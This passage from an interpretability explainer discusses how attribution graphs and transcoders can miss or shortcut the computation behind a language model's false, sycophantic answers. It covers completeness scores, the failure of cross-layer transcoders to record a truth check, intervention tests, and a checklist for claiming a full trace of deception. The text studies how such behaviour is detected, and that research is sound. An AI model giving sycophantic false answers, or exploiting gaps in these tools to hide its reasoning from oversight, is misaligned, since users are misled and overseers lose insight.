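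Looking for backups gets harder as models grow because there are more pairs of heads to test. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, which make about 524,000 pairs, while a 70-billion-parameter Llama has 5,120 heads and about 13 million pairs. A backup can also be spread across many components that each compensate a little, as seems to have happened in Kamath and colleagues' "Aunt Sally" example.

When a circuit in a large model fails a necessity test, therefore, either the circuit matters little or the model has another route to the same answer. Pandey's shared heads are hard to interpret for this reason, since they were weakly sufficient but not necessary in the 70-billion-parameter models. Ameisen and colleagues consider necessity a somewhat restrictive standard, because several mechanisms often contribute to an answer in parallel. That is a good reason to keep studying a component that fails the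 test, but a claim that the component is important still needs other evidence.

### The replacement and completeness scores

Even if the features in an attribution graph pass all these tests, error nodes may account for much of the answer. Two scores measure how much the features explain. Both use the pruning algorithm's matrix B, which contains each node's total influence on every other node.

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that comes from the prompt along paths made up entirely of features:

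replacement = Σₑ B(t, e)

Here t is the output and e runs over the prompt's tokens. Every path begins at a prompt token or an error node, so the remaining influence comes from error nodes.

The completeness score gives credit for partly explained paths:

completeness = Σᵥ B(t, v) · f(v) / Σᵥ B(t, v)

In this formula, v runs over the features and the output, which has a weight of 1. The fraction f(v) is the share of v's direct input that does not come from error nodes.

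In the earlier Sydney graph, for example, error nodes supply half of the input to the "say something false" feature. Suppose all of the input to the "correct answer" feature comes from prompt tokens. The output gets 8.3% of its input directly from an error node.

| Node v | B(t, v) | f(v) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1.000 | 0.917 | 0.917 |
| "Correct answer" feature | 0.333 | 1.000 | 0.333 |
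| "Say something false" feature | 0.583 | 0.500 | 0.292 |
| Total | 1.917 | | 1.542 |

The completeness score is 1.542 / 1.917, or about 0.80. The replacement score is 0.333 × 1 + 0.583 × 0.5, or about 0.63. Half of what activates the decisive feature in this graph is unknown, even though the completeness score is fairly high.

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, report values for Qwen3-8B-Base, a 36-layer model. Their transcoder keeps the 360 highest-scoring features at each token, regardless of layer. They compared this method with three other ways of choosing active features for a cross-layer transcoder, using the same 100 prompts.

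| How the transcoder chooses features | Active features per token | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest across all layers | 360 | 0.617 | 0.902 |
| JumpReLU threshold | 452 | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Ten strongest in each layer | 360 | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Strongest across a training batch, then fixed thresholds | 289 | 0.578 | 0.889 |

Even with the best method, error nodes supply about 38% of the influence on an average prediction. The replacement score is much lower than the completeness score because the small unexplained share of input at each step compounds along a path. If 90% of the input at every step comes from explained nodes, only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the influence along a five-step path avoids error nodes.

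These averages may be too optimistic for false answers. Zhuo and colleagues kept only prompts for which the model predicted the next word of the text correctly and that word had not already appeared in the prompt. A sycophantic answer of "Sydney" would fail both conditions, because it is wrong and repeats a word from the user's prompt. The transcoders also reconstruct the middle layers worst. With ten features per layer, they left more than 40% of the variance in layers 15 to 19 unexplained, and the new method reduced this by less than two percentage points. In other models, researchers have found truth directions and the effects of users' opinions at roughly this depth, so a graph may be least complete in the layers where a model would check whether an answer is true.

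Larger transcoders would help, but each increase in size helps only a little. Zhuo and colleagues found that doubling the number of features cuts the unexplained variance by about 11%. If that trend continued, halving the unexplained variance would take about 76 times as many features.

The published diagram of a circuit usually explains less than the full graph. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, the completeness score was 0.87 with light pruning and 0.70 with their default setting, counting pruned nodes as errors. They deliberately do not score their simplified diagrams. The graph treats attention as fixed, so it could score 1.0 on both measures without explaining why a head attended to the user's "Sydney".

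High scores therefore don't guarantee a useful explanation. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of their prompts, and they say that even in those cases their findings cover a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

### The right output by a different route

Both scores assume that the features use the same method as the MLPs they replace. But a transcoder can reproduce a model's activity by a different method, just as two sorting programs can produce the same list using different algorithms. The graph would then accurately describe the transcoder's method but not the model's.

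Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note, gives a simple case. The model is a single layer that computes the absolute value of each number in its input, using two neurons per number:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. With varied training data, a transcoder learned almost exactly these two functions for each number. Olah then made 5% of the data a single repeated input, with a 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder developed a feature for that whole input, although the model has no special mechanism for it. This reduces activity because one feature can replace three. Similarly, a transcoder could learn a feature for a frequently repeated sentence about Canberra even if the model works out the answer from its parts.

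*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) describes a problem that matters more for tracing false answers. Cross-layer transcoders can turn a computation with several steps into a set of one-step shortcuts. The researchers demonstrated this in a small network that they built by hand to compute

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. According to an informal account of the experiment, the network's first layer works out the two XORs and its second layer combines them. The cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly, but none of its second-layer features was ever active. Its first-layer features recognised whole combinations of inputs and wrote the final answer directly. Removing the second layer's only neuron from the real network would destroy the answer, yet the transcoder's graph contains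 no such step. Per-layer transcoders recovered both steps.

The training penalty favors such shortcuts because it depends on the length of a feature's decoder vectors when they are joined into one. If a feature writes equally strongly to nine layers, the joined vector is only √9 = 3 times as long as it would be for one layer. Using one early feature can therefore incur a smaller penalty than using separate features for each step.

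A transcoder might shorten the computation behind a false answer in the same way. Suppose the model first marks the user's "Sydney" as false and then overrides that judgment. A cross-layer transcoder could connect the user's words directly to the answer and leave out the judgment. If such a graph shows no truth check, that is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't do one.

It is much less certain how often this happens in real language models. The same researchers compared graphs of Gemma 2 2B completing a passage from a well-known software licence. The model appeared to combine general features for lists of verbs with some memorised text in the per-layer graph, but to rely purely on memorisation in the cross-layer graph. Steering the verb features also changed the model's continuation of an invented licence, which supports the per-layer account. But nobody knows the correct circuit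 for the original passage, and the per-layer transcoders might have added steps that the model itself does not take.

*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* (2025), from the interpretability company Goodfire, tested a cross-layer transcoder on a computation that others had already partly explained. Goodfire gave GPT-2 Small the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should complete with a number above 11. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found in 2023 that certain MLP neurons raise the scores of later years and lower those of earlier ones.

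The transcoder had nearly 590,000 features, and many of the influential ones were relevant to the task. Several were active just before larger numbers in ordinary text. But their effects on the answer were less regular than those of the original neurons. One of the most influential features made numbers above 60 more likely, almost regardless of the starting year. Another affected the answer only when the starting year was 11, which looks more like an entry in a lookup table than a comparison. A third made small numbers more likely, the opposite of what the task requires.

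Goodfire concludes that the method finds interesting structure with little manual work, but may break a mechanism down differently from how the model does. The experiment can't settle whether the transcoder was unfaithful. Goodfire chose the features from a single prompt, measured each one's direct effect in isolation, and did not test the circuit by removing it. Selecting features across many prompts might have given a cleaner result.

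In one defence of transcoders, Olah argues that a transcoder can't diverge very far from the model's own computation, because it has to match the model's activity after each layer. Two sorting programs with identical memory after every step would probably be using the same algorithm. This argument is good for per-layer transcoders but works less well for cross-layer ones, because the toy network's transcoder matched every layer's output and still skipped a step.

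Another reply is that shortcuts may not work in realistic models. The toy network has only 16 possible inputs, so a few features can cover them all, but a language model receives far too many different inputs for that. Zhuo and colleagues found that their transcoder used the most features in the middle layers of Qwen, with a peak of about 14 in layer 16, so it had not moved everything into the first few layers. But it used more early features than the difficulty of those layers would suggest, and fewer than one per token in the last layer, which is consistent with some shortcuts.

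Researchers can also try to train more faithful transcoders. Olah suggests penalising differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's, so that both respond similarly to small changes in their input. In the toy example, this removed the feature for the repeated input. Matching the Jacobian perfectly would probably be unwise in a language model, because neurons that serve several concepts produce small responses that a clean explanation should leave out.

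For existing transcoders, the most useful response is to measure how well they predict the effects of interventions in the original model. Ameisen and colleagues compared the graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another with the actual effect of ablating the first feature, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. They also made the same changes in the original model and in the local replacement model. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, and the replacement model predicted the direction of an effect more reliably than its size. These results support short sections of a graph more than a long chain from the user's words to the answer.

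Some confirmations are weaker than they look. Direct effects between features can match the graph by construction, so Lindsey and colleagues regard a change in the model's output as the most important evidence. Ameisen and colleagues typically try several layers and report the one with the largest effect, which makes a positive result easier to get.

### Labelled groups against random ones

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, tested groups of features in Gemma 2 2B against matched random sets. They labelled each feature by its activity across several related prompts. For example, one feature seemed to respond to the word "is" in the Dallas prompt. Across five more prompts, it was active on various small words just before "capital", so they labelled it "say capital". They then used fixed rules to combine features with the same role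 and name.

To test the groups, Birardi and Paulo took two prompts of the same kind, then suppressed the groups for the first prompt's subject and amplified those for the second's. They counted a swap as successful if the model's continuation contained the first token of the second prompt's answer. Each random set had the same number of features in the same layers, but none from the relevant groups. Attention could change freely during the test, unlike in Ameisen and colleagues' perturbation experiments.

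| Question | Pairs | Success with labelled groups | Success with random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author who created a character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company that makes a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The labelled groups did much better in every domain, so the labels identify features that matter. Birardi and Paulo had developed their rules on the state capitals, so the low rate for paintings also shows why a circuit needs testing on new kinds of facts.

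Influential features might produce such effects whatever their labels. To check this, the researchers tried to redirect prompts about 49 other states to "Austin". They succeeded in 40 cases with their own groups of features and in 38 with groups labelled by a person. With the most influential features, chosen without regard to their labels, they succeeded in at most 6, and with random features in none. Lim and colleagues' study of secret strings lacks this kind of comparison, since its controls came from the same dictionary.

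The swaps are weaker evidence about the model's intermediate steps. For each pair, Birardi and Paulo could change features for the city, the state, the capital or any combination, and they counted the most successful version. They also searched for a strength that worked, and they treated the random sets the same way. But amplifying features for "Austin" may produce "Austin" even if the model never uses the features for "Texas". A similar test of sycophancy would have to exclude features for the answer itself.

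The same experiment shows that a graph score and an intervention measure different things, because a small group of features can control an answer without accounting for most of the computation behind it. For the Dallas prompt, the automatic groups contained 458 features and had a replacement score of 0.53. The human groups contained 21 features and scored 0.30, yet they redirected the model almost as often.

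### A checklist for claims of a complete trace

Anyone who claims to have traced the whole path from a question to a deceptive answer should be able to answer yes to these questions:

1. Does the model still represent the correct answer in the same conversation, after reading whatever prompts the false one?
2. Does the trace include an assessment of truth that occurs before the false answer, and does changing that assessment change the answer?
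3. Does the trace connect all five links, from reading the question to producing the words, and explain why attention heads move the relevant information?
4. Does removing the circuit restore the true answer, after the researcher has looked for components that compensate?
5. Does copying the circuit's activity into an honest run on a different question produce a false answer to that question?
6. Do random components fail when the researcher matches their number, layers, activity and the size of the change?
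7. Does the result hold for new facts and wordings, without damaging the model's other abilities or its response to harmless instructions?
8. Do the reported scores cover the simplified circuit, and is the share of influence from error nodes small at the steps that decide the answer?
9. Do interventions in the original model confirm each intermediate step, including steps that a cross-layer transcoder might skip?
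10. If the claim is about deception, does the model's behaviour depend on what the other party believes?
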